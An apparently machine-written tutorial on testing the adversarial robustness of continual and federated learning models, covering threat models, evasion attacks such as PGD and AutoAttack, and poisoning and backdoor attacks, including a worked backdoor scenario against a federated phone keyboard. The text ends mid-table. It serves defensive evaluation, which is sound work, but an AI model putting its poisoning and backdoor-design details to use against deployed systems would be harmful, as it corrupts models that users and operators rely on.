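# Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Continual and Federated Learning Models

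## Continual learning, federated learning and adversarial inputs

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately tampers with its inputs or training. Researchers built most of the standard tests for models that train once on a single pooled dataset and then stay fixed. Continual and federated learning models do not fit that description. A continual learner changes as it trains on one task after another, and a federated model trains across many phones, hospitals or companies that do not share their data.

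### Learning tasks in sequence

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks when most of the data from earlier tasks are no longer available. An organisation that still has all its old data can instead retrain from scratch on everything. Companies tend to do this despite the computing cost, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Continual learning is for cases where storage or computing costs rule out retraining, such as a small device that has to learn on the spot.

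The main obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of old abilities when a neural network trains on something new. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures its errors on the training data. If those data come only from the new task, nothing keeps the weights near the values that solved the old one. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the damage would be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on earlier tasks would mostly cancel out. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that even a little training on new data caused drastic forgetting. The same network can learn both tasks if it sees their examples mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the cause.

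The difficulty of the problem depends on what the model must decide at test time. Suppose it first learns to tell cats from dogs and later cows from horses. In the task-incremental setting, the model receives each test image with a label for its task, so it only chooses between cat and dog or between cow and horse. In the class-incremental setting, it must choose among all four animals, although it never trained on cats and cows together. A third setting, domain-incremental learning, keeps the same classes but changes the conditions, such as the weather in which a car drives.

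Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran the same methods in each setting on two standard image collections. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits. Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of small colour photographs into ten tasks of ten classes. The table gives percentage accuracy after the last task, averaged over all tasks.

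| Training method | Split MNIST, task-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, task-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 84.32 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 7.71 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.06 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 8.24 |
| Replay, 100 stored examples per class | 98.98 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 37.57 |
| All tasks at once | 99.67 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 49.78 |

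The 19.89% is roughly the score of a network that recognises only the last two digits, since two digits out of ten make up about a fifth of the test set. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, looks nearly perfect in one setting and useless in the other. A continual-learning score therefore means little unless the reader knows the setting. The same is true of scores under attack, because an attacker who alters a picture of a zero in Split MNIST can push it towards only one wrong answer in the task-incremental setting, but towards nine in the class-incremental setting.

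Replay is the method that did well in every setting. The learner keeps a replay buffer, a small store of past examples, and goes on training on it while it learns the new task. At each step it computes the loss on a batch of new data and the loss on a batch from the buffer, and adds the two:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{current}} + \ell_{\text{replay}}$$

In the 2022 comparison, the buffer held 100 examples per class, compared with about 6,000 per digit in the full MNIST training set and 500 per class in CIFAR-100. The model trains repeatedly on these few examples, which stand in for all the data it previously saw from each class. This matters both for robustness and for attacks that insert bad examples into the buffer.

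### Learning across many clients

In federated learning, clients compute model updates on their own data and a server combines the updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), a paper about phones. Text typed on a phone is useful for training a keyboard's language model, but it is private and there is a lot of it, so they proposed leaving the text where it is and sending the model to the phone.

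Training runs in rounds, which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break into five steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients that are currently eligible, for instance phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current model weights and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model for some steps on its own data.
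4. The server collects the results, dropping clients that take too long.
5. The server combines the results into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

The formula for combining the results is the aggregation rule. Federated averaging, the original rule, takes a mean in which clients with more data count for more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Continual Learning on Non-Centralized Devices*, write it in essentially this form:

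$$w^{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k^{t+1}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, $w_k^{t+1}$ is the set of weights that client $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is its number of training examples and $n$ is the total over the clients taking part. Suppose three clients hold 100, 100 and 800 examples and return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for one weight. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78. The server receives the three returned values but not the data behind them.

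Federated learning is deployed in two main forms. Cross-device learning involves very many clients, up to ten billion by Avent and colleagues' estimate, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in each round. Any one phone will probably take part at most once, and at least one in twenty of those chosen may drop out. Cross-silo learning joins 2 to 100 institutions, such as hospitals or banks, that are almost always available and mostly take part in every round. This difference affects security as well as engineering, because a single corrupted phone may have no noticeable effect, while a single corrupted hospital contributes a large share of the training and can try again every round.

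In both forms, the clients' data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Federated data are typically non-IID because the distribution varies between clients. For example, people write the same letter with different strokes, and kangaroos appear far more often in Australian photographs than in others. One label can cover very different things, as houses look different around the world, and two users may label the same sentence differently because their tastes differ. Clients also hold very unequal amounts of data.

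*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) collects published results showing how non-IID data lowers accuracy. In one set of MNIST experiments, accuracy after 100 rounds ranged from 93.79% to 98.53% with IID data. When each client held at most two of the ten digits, it ranged from 71.64% to 95.85%. The bottom of the range fell far more than the top, and some results hardly suffered. The benchmark partitions are artificial, though. Researchers usually make non-IID data by splitting an existing dataset by label, which imitates differences in how common each label is among clients but leaves out most of the other ways their data can differ.

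In federated continual learning, which combines the two kinds of training, each client receives its own sequence of tasks while the shared model is still being trained. Li and colleagues point out that forgetting then has two sources. A client's new data can overwrite what its local model learned, and clients that collect data quickly and communicate often can outweigh the others in the average.

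### What an adversarial input is

An adversarial input is a test input altered, usually too slightly to matter to a person, to make a trained model get it wrong. Arithmetic is enough to explain how this works in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

Take an image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and let the classifier compute the score

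$$s(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_4$$

A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), the score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the answer is "cat", which we assume is correct. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.05, a limit called the perturbation budget and written ε. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, which gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65). The score is now 0.90 − 0.45 + 0.75 − 1.30 = −0.1, so the answer changes to "dog".

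The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which is the largest drop possible within the budget. This image is therefore safe against any budget below 0.3 / 8 = 0.0375. For a linear classifier, we can compute the exact budget at which each input fails.

The four-pixel example understates the attack, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight were +1 or −1, a coordinated change of 0.05 per pixel would move the score by 39.2, whereas random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and move it by about 1.4. A model can therefore classify noisy images correctly and still fail against an attacker who makes changes of the same size, so testing with random noise can't replace testing with an attack.

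In a deep network, the gradient plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. It gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. But the gradient changes as the image changes, so one step along it no longer gives the worst case. Attackers have to search for the worst case with methods such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, or AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks.

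### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Let $f$ be a classifier and $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ the test inputs with their correct labels. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the model classifies correctly:

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

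For accuracy under attack one must first say which changes the attacker may make. The usual perturbation set is

$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size. With $p = \infty$ the size is the largest change to any single pixel, as in the example above. With $p = 2$ it is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot. The same number ε means quite different things under the two measures.

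Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a named attack has chosen a perturbation $\delta_i$ from $S$ for each of them:

$$A_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta_i) = y_i\big], \qquad \delta_i \in S$$

What one would like to know is the worst case, in which an input counts as correct only if no perturbation in $S$ fools the model:

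$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

Accuracy measured under attack is always at least as high as worst-case accuracy, because an input still counts as correct if the attack misses a perturbation that would cause an error. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, and much of the work in a good evaluation goes into ruling this out.

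The attack success rate often appears beside these two numbers, and readers easily confuse it with them. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then turns 540 of those 900 into errors. Clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 36%. The attack success rate is 60%, because it is usually calculated only over the images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

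### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial inputs generated along the way. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, state its objective in the standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

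The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each training example that raises the loss $\ell$ the most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the altered examples over the data distribution $D$. In practice, the two steps alternate, batch by batch. For a continual learner with a replay buffer, Mi and colleagues keep the formula and draw examples from both the current task and the buffer.

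In their experiments on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of photographs into tasks, adversarial training improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. Without it, a model trained on all classes at once reached 91.81% clean accuracy and 0.00% under a 20-step PGD attack. With it, the figures were 79.33% and 50.93%. For a class-incremental learner with a buffer of 200 examples, the loss was larger and the gain smaller. Clean accuracy fell from 48.80% to 28.18%, and robust accuracy rose only from 0.27% to 17.86%. With 5,120 stored examples, adversarial training gave 61.88% clean accuracy and 27.28% robust accuracy, both higher than with 200 examples but still well below the results for the model trained on all classes at once.

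Adversarial training speeds up forgetting in a continual learner, at least when the learner applies it to all examples. This is partly because attacking an example from the new task raises the model's scores for wrong classes, including classes from earlier tasks. Training then pushes those scores down harder than it would for a clean example, which reduces accuracy on the old classes.

Adversarial training is harder in a federated setting. It usually needs many passes over the data, and Avent and colleagues noted that a cross-device system may see each example only a few times. The clients' phones must also supply the computing power to generate the attacks. Choosing a sensible ε is harder too when nobody can inspect the training data beforehand. In every kind of model, adversarial training typically helps only against the type of perturbation used in training.

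### When the attacker acts

An evasion attack happens at test time, when training is over and the weights are fixed. The attacker changes only the input, as in the four-pixel example. Robust accuracy, as defined above, measures only resistance to evasion.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or model updates during training so that the finished model fails. Data poisoning might involve changing the examples' labels or features. In federated learning, a malicious client can attack more directly by skipping the training program and sending the server arbitrary values. Corrupted data also produce a corrupted update, so data poisoning is effectively a special case of update poisoning, and probably a weaker one.

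A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the model fail only on inputs that contain a chosen trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and makes the model label them as birds. At test time, the attacker adds the same mark to a picture of any green car, and the model labels it a bird. Backdoors usually require the attacker to act during both training and testing, but some require only the first step. If the attacker teaches the model that all green cars are birds, it will mislabel ordinary photographs of green cars without any added mark. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so its accuracy on clean data barely changes and doesn't reveal the attack.

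A model trained once on pooled data finishes training before anyone uses it, and a malicious data supplier typically has to choose the poisoned data in advance. A malicious federated client that takes part repeatedly can watch how the shared model changes and adjust its attack from round to round. In continual learning, each new task starts another period of training, possibly long after the model has gone into service. A poisoned example that gets into the replay buffer may also continue to affect the model after its own task is over.

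### Changing models and exposed weights

A continual learner is a series of models $f_1, f_2, \ldots, f_T$, one after each task, with different weights. Each needs its own attack, because a perturbation computed for $f_2$ may not fool $f_3$, and $f_3$ may have weaknesses that $f_2$ lacked. Each model also needs testing on inputs from every task so far. Five tasks give 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 combinations of model and task, and ten tasks give 55, each with a clean and a robust accuracy. The usual summaries, final average accuracy and forgetting, reduce these results to two numbers, which can hide that a model was easy to fool for months between two updates.

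An attacker may already have a federated model's weights, because the server must send them to every client it selects for training. Avent and colleagues therefore consider the black-box attacker, who can only send inputs and observe the outputs, generally the wrong assumption for federated learning. A phone that took part in one round has the model from that round, which may be many rounds out of date. A hospital that takes part in every round, or an attacker who controls a large pool of phones, can follow the model to the end of training. Testing a model with an attack that never uses the weights measures its robustness against outsiders, but gives the operator very little information about its robustness against participants.

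## Stating the threat model

A robust accuracy of 60% applies only to the particular attacker tested. The same model might score close to zero against a better-informed attacker. A threat model is a written description of the attacker, prepared before the test begins. It should be specific enough that two teams using it would run much the same test and agree on whether the attack succeeded.

### What the statement contains

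The threat model should state the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and time of access, and what counts as success. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines standard terms for most of these in its AI 100-2 taxonomy. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attackers' goals into three. An availability attack makes the model useless to everyone, an integrity attack makes it produce errors that suit the attacker, and a privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data. Robust accuracy concerns integrity, and privacy needs different tests.

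The word "targeted" is ambiguous when describing an attacker's goal. In an evasion attack, it means the attacker wants one particular wrong class. In federated poisoning, it means the attacker wants errors on a few chosen inputs and normal behaviour on the rest, as Avent and colleagues point out. It is safer to state which inputs the attacker wants to fail and what the attacker wants the model to output for them.

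An attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box to white-box. White-box usually means that the attacker has the model's weights, but NIST's definition also requires full knowledge of the training data. Under that definition, a federated client who has the global weights but has never seen the other clients' data is a grey-box attacker. The distinction hardly matters for evasion, because an attacker needs only the weights and a labelled input to compute a gradient, and most researchers would call the attack white-box. A threat model should still specify what the attacker knows about the weights, the training data, the classes, the aggregation rule and any defence.

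The taxonomy has six entries for what attackers can do. They may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the test inputs or the source code, or they may have query access. The sixth entry, "label limit", covers attackers who can supply training examples but can't choose the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing service, but antivirus tools label it. A threat model needs to quantify most of these abilities, using figures such as the perturbation budget ε, the number of queries, the share of poisoned examples or the number of corrupted clients.

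Time of access needs more detail than for an ordinary model. NIST places each attack in either the training stage or the deployment stage, but a continual learner returns to training with every task, and a federated client can help train a model one week and use it to attack other clients the next. The statement should therefore specify which version of the model the attacker holds, in which rounds or tasks the attacker can act, and which version the attack must work on. Avent and colleagues also ask whether attackers can adapt as training goes on, and whether corrupted clients can coordinate within a round or pass information to clients in later rounds.

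*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact example of a threat model for federated poisoning. The attacker wants to lower the global model's accuracy on all test inputs, knows the aggregation rule, controls 20% of the clients and sees the global parameters in every round. Unless the paper specifies otherwise, the attacker also knows the honest clients' gradients, which a client would not normally see because honest clients send their updates only to the server. The paper uses 20% to match earlier studies.

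They don't state how far accuracy must fall for the attack to succeed. Without a threshold, two teams could disagree about whether a fall from 80% to 77% means the attack or the defence succeeded. The testers should set the threshold, the test inputs and the number of repeated runs in advance.

### Attackers in federated learning

The weakest attacker worth considering is an outsider with query access. If the model returns confidence scores, the outsider can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the outsider can search along the boundary where the label changes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, so a test that stops at 100 queries may miss a practical attack. The outsider can also train a substitute model, use its gradients to create adversarial inputs,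 and try those inputs on the real model.

A threat model that limits attackers to querying the model is accurate only while the model stays on the operator's own computers. Many cross-device models end up on the phones of people who never took part in training. Avent and colleagues distinguish a partially compromised phone, which gives an attacker black-box access to the model, from a fully compromised one, which exposes the weights. An operator who releases the model to the public should assume that some outsiders have the weights, and should therefore run a white-box test.

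A client that received the global weights can use them after training to attack other clients. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim et al., 2023) gives the example of a shared spam filter. A malicious client adjusts a message until it gets past the filter on its own machine, then sends it to the others. The server and other clients can't detect this during training because the attacker prepares the attack locally afterwards. When every client has the same model, the attacker has the victim's exact weights, so this case calls for a white-box test.

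In personalised federated learning, by contrast, the clients train together but each ends up with a model fitted to its own data, so the attacker's model is only similar to the victim's. For the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, suppose the attacker's model has the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, while the victim's has 2, 1, 3 and −2. With ε = 0.05, the attacker brightens the second pixel, which raises the victim's score instead of lowering it. The total drop is 0.05 × (2 − 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.3, whereas an attacker with the victim's weights could achieve 0.4. An image that scores 0.35 on the victim's model would still be classified correctly after the first attack but not after the second.

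Kim and colleagues call this grey-box access, and in their measurements client-to-client attacks succeeded less often against personalised models than against a shared one. To test for this threat, an evaluator computes the attack on one client's model and tries it on another's. Ten hospitals give 90 ordered pairs to test, since an attack from A on B may work better than one from B on A. If several clients might collude, the test should also include attacks that combine the gradients of all their models. A white-box attack on each personalised model is still worth running, because it shows what would happen if someone stole that client's weights.

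A client that corrupts its data but runs the training program unmodified represents an attacker who can influence what a device records but can't tamper with its software. Testing this threat requires two training runs, one with the poisoned data and one without. If the attacker can see the global weights in the rounds it joins, the test should let it use them to design the poison.

A client that corrupts its update has more freedom than one that corrupts only its data. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a client controls its own loss function, learning rate and number of training passes, and can observe the global model. The test should therefore give the attacker the current weights and the aggregation rule, and let it design updates to get past that rule. Avent and colleagues argue that a defence that works against this attacker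 would also work against poisoned data. This holds only if the number of attackers is the same, and they note that far more clients may be able to corrupt their data than their updates.

Finally, the server may be dishonest. A server that follows the protocol but reads everything passing through it already has the global weights, so if its operator later attacks users, the white-box evasion test applies. A server that tampers with training can replace the model with another. No robust accuracy score can rule this out, and a robust aggregation rule gives no protection when the attacker applies it. Clients would need proof that the server combined their updates as promised. Avent and colleagues mention cryptographic methods for this, including zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the data. Studies of poisoning by clients usually assume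 an honest server, and those that do should state the assumption in their threat model.

### Attackers in continual learning

The simplest attacker to test against has full access to the current model, so the matching test is a white-box attack on each new version. According to *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025), most earlier work on robust continual learning implicitly assumed this attacker.

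Kim and Lee studied an attacker who holds an earlier version, perhaps from an old release of an app. The attacker computes a perturbation on the model $f_a$, saved after task $a$, and uses it against the final model $f_T$. They define the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR}_{a \to T} = \frac{\sum_{(x,y) \in D_{1:a}} \mathbf{1}[f_T(x) = y]\;\mathbf{1}[f_T(x'_a) \ne y]}{\sum_{(x,y) \in D_{1:a}} \mathbf{1}[f_T(x) = y]}$$

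where $D_{1:a}$ contains the test inputs from tasks 1 to $a$, and $x'_a$ is the input $x$ after the attacker has altered it using $f_a$. Later tasks don't count because the old model never learned their classes. Suppose the attacker has the version from after task 3, and the final model still recognises only 1,200 of those three tasks' 3,000 test images. The other 1,800 drop out, so the formula doesn't credit the attacker with errors that the model makes through forgetting. In Kim and Lee's experiments, attacks from earlier versions often worked nearly as well as direct ones.

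Other attackers act during training. An attacker who can poison a single task contributes some of its data and has no access to the rest. Vassilev and colleagues describe similar real incidents. In 2016, users took less than 24 hours to poison Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family so that the system would misclassify it. These systems did not learn in separate tasks, but in each case the attackers targeted a model already in use and relied on it being updated.

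The threat model for this attacker should state which task is poisoned, what share of its examples the attacker controls, and whether the attacker chooses the labels. The testers then train the model on the whole sequence of tasks with and without the poison. They should repeat this with the poison in different tasks, because poison in an early task is followed by more training that can weaken its effect, but it also spends more time in the replay buffer.

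Some attacks are useful only if they survive later updates. An attacker might plant a backdoor in March and need it in June, with no access to the model in between. Vassilev and colleagues report that federated models forget most backdoors if the corrupted clients stop taking part regularly. Backdoors last longer when attackers put them in the parameters that the model uses least. Testing for the backdoor straight after the poisoned task can therefore overstate the danger. The test gives a fairer estimate of how long the backdoor lasts if the attacker can choose which parameters to put it in.

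The same problem arises in evasion when the attacker can't change an input after releasing it, as with a printed sticker. The sticker is designed against the current model but will also be used against later versions. Testers can use Kim and Lee's method, but they need to test each altered input after every update it has to withstand.

### Matching each attacker to a test

The table treats personalised clients separately, because they need a different test from clients that share one model.

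| Attacker | What the attacker has | Required test | White-box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with query access | The model's outputs | Query attack with a stated limit, and a transfer attack from a substitute model | No |
| Client using the shared global model | The victims' exact weights | Gradient attack on the global model, scored on each client's data | Yes |
| Client using a personalised model | Weights similar to the victim's | Attack computed on one client's model and tried on another's, over many pairs | Only on the attacker's own model |
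| Client who corrupts its data | Its own examples, and the global weights if it can read them | Training runs with and without the poisoned data | If the client can read the weights |
| Client who corrupts its update | Free choice of update, and the global weights in its rounds | Training runs with updates designed against the aggregation rule | Yes |
| Dishonest server | The global weights and control of aggregation | Proof of correct aggregation, plus a gradient attack on the global model | Yes, for evasion |
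| Holder of the current continual model | The newest weights | Gradient attack after every update, on all tasks so far | Yes |
| Holder of an earlier version | Old weights | Attack computed on the old version and tried on the current one | Only on the old version |
| Attacker who poisons a single task | A share of one task's data | Training runs with and without the poison, repeated for different tasks | If the attacker has the weights |
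| Attacker whose attack must survive updates | Access that ends at a stated date | Attack made before that date and measured after every later update | If the attacker has the weights |

An operator who has time for only one evasion test should normally choose the white-box one. Any perturbation an outsider can find within the same ε is also available to someone with the weights, so a sound white-box result also bounds the damage from outsiders. But it provides little evidence about robustness to poisoning.

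### A phone keyboard trained across devices

Google uses federated learning in Gboard, its phone keyboard. The threat model below is for a hypothetical keyboard of the same kind, with sizes within the ranges that Avent and colleagues give for cross-device systems. The attacker wants to advertise a brand.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | One shared model suggests the next word. Training uses 10 million phones and 3,000 rounds, with 1,000 phones chosen at random in each round. The server averages the updates and sees only their sum. |
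| Goal | After a chosen phrase, the keyboard suggests the attacker's brand first. Other suggestions stay normal. |
| Knowledge | The training program, the aggregation rule and the global weights in any round that includes one of the attacker's phones. The attacker doesn't see other people's text or updates. |
| Abilities | The attacker controls 1,000 phones, which share information and can send any update. The attacker can't change the server or what other people type. |
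| Time of access | Any round of training, with freedom to adapt from one round to the next. Access ends when training ends. |
| Success | In at least one of five training runs, the released model suggests the brand first in 50% or more of 1,000 new sentences containing the phrase. Accuracy on ordinary text stays within 0.5 percentage points of a run without the attacker. |

This statement has no perturbation bound ε because the attacker never modifies the victim's input. For the same reason, a white-box evasion test would not measure the threat to this keyboard. The attacker does have the weights during training, so the testers must let the simulated attacker use them to design its updates.

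The limit on lost accuracy belongs under success because the operator would probably notice a larger fall and withdraw the model. The line about the server matters because hiding individual updates, which protects users' privacy, also makes it hard for the server to compare them and discard the odd ones. A test that used a defence based on such comparisons would be testing a different system.

These numbers determine how often the attacker can act. Each round includes an average of 1,000 × 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.1 compromised phones, or about 300 malicious updates over the whole of training. If the testers assumed instead that the attacker controlled 20% of clients, there would be 2 million compromised phones and about 200 in every round. The two assumptions lead to very different tests, regardless of how many phones an attacker could really obtain.

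A laboratory is unlikely to simulate 10 million phones. It could simulate 100,000 clients, 10 of them malicious, and still choose 1,000 per round. The attacker would again send about 300 updates, but each simulated client would take part about 30 times, while a real phone would take part 0.3 times on average. The difference matters little if the attacker's phones share everything they learn. If they act alone, the simulation gives each one far more chances to adapt than a real phone would have.

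### An image classifier that gains classes each month

Suppose an online marketplace checks sellers' photographs for banned goods. Its classifier starts in January with 20 classes, four of them banned, and learns five more each month. The classifier is part of the sellers' app, and the marketplace rechecks every listing after each update. A seller wants to keep a banned item on sale.

| Part | Statement |
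|---|---|
| System | A class-incremental classifier with a replay buffer. There is a new release every month from January to December. |
| Goal | The classifier assigns a photograph of a banned item to any permitted class. |
| Knowledge | The weights of the current release and all earlier ones, the list of classes and the defence. The seller has no access to future releases or the replay buffer. |
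| Abilities | The seller can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range, once, before uploading the photograph. |
| Time of access | The seller prepares the photograph in one month and can't change it during the next three. |
| Success | The photograph gets past the current release and the next three. The classifier fails the test if more than 5% of eligible photographs do so for any starting month. |

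A photograph is eligible if all four releases recognise the unaltered version correctly. The budget of 8/255 is the one Kim and Lee used for small colour photographs. The marketplace might need a larger budget, since a seller can edit the whole picture.

An ordinary untargeted attack doesn't quite fit this goal because it counts any error as a success. Moving the photograph from one banned class to another would count, but it wouldn't help the seller. The testers should make the attack raise the score of the most promising permitted class. They should also let it use all the releases so far, because a perturbation that fools the January, February and March versions together may have a better chance of fooling April's.

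The full test has nine runs of four releases each, one starting in each month from January to September. The testers have to follow individual photographs through each run. If 1,000 photographs are eligible, and altered versions of 600 fool the March release and 500 fool April's, the share that fools both could be anything from 10% to 50%. The testers can't work out the actual share from the two monthly averages.

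The marketplace needs a second statement if it also trains on sellers' photographs. A seller might supply 1% of the training images for one month's new classes, while staff choose the labels. The seller's goal could be a backdoor that makes the classifier accept any banned item photographed beside a certain logo. The seller loses access to training at the end of the month and succeeds if the backdoor works in each of the next three releases. To test this, the marketplace would train two copies of the classifier from that month onwards, one with the seller's images and one without, and compare how often the two copies accept banned items with and without the logo at each release.

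## Generating the adversarial inputs and checking the attack

After the threat model defines which changes an attacker may make, the tester searches for a permitted change to each test input that makes the model fail. Published tests often miss such changes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used one fixed set of attacks to retest 49 models from recently published defences, and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

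### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from the original input, or from a random point within the perturbation budget, and repeats one update:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\nabla_x \ell$ is the gradient of the loss, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far each pixel moves. The projection $P$ then moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. This version applies when the limit is on the change to each pixel. With a Euclidean limit, the attack uses the gradient's direction instead of its signs.

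The four-pixel classifier from the first section has the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2. It gives the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6) a score of 0.3, which means "cat". With the usual loss for two classes, $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, the gradient at this image is about (−0.85, 0.43, −1.28, 0.85). If the step size is 0.03, the first step produces (0.47, 0.43, 0.27, 0.63), which scores 0.06 and is still "cat". A second step gives (0.44, 0.46, 0.24, 0.66), but every pixel is now 0.06 from its original value, which is more than the budget of 0.05 allows. The projection moves the image back to (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65), which scores −0.1, or "dog".

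In a linear model the signs never change, so one large step would have done just as well. In a deep network they do change, and a badly chosen step size can defeat the attack. Suppose the score depends on the change $\delta$ to a single pixel:

$$s(\delta) = 1000(\delta - 0.02)^2 - 0.1$$

The unaltered image again scores 0.3, and any change between 0.01 and 0.03 makes the score negative. With a step size of 0.05, the attack jumps to $\delta = 0.05$, where the score is 0.8 and the gradient sends the next step back to $\delta = 0$. The attack alternates between these two points however long it runs. With a step size of 0.02, it succeeds on its first step.

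Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best point found so far. In the one-pixel example, ignoring a momentum term that smooths the path, the step would shrink from 0.1 to 0.05 and then to 0.025, which is small enough to find the error.

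The choice of loss can also make an attack fail. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, has almost no gradient when the probability of the correct class is close to 1. Suppose the logits are 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before, but the probability of the second class falls to about $10^{-87}$. In 32-bit arithmetic that rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction in which to change the input.

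For this reason Croce and Hein also use a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. The denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest across all classes. In the example, the loss is −2/3 both before and after the multiplication.

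### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so two testers can't get different results by tuning them differently:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps to raise the loss.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR tries to move the image into one particular wrong class. It does this for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, taking 100 steps each time.
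- FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, again for nine wrong classes and 100 steps each. The attack succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models that Croce and Hein tested.

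| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, defence A | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, defence B | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, defence C | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
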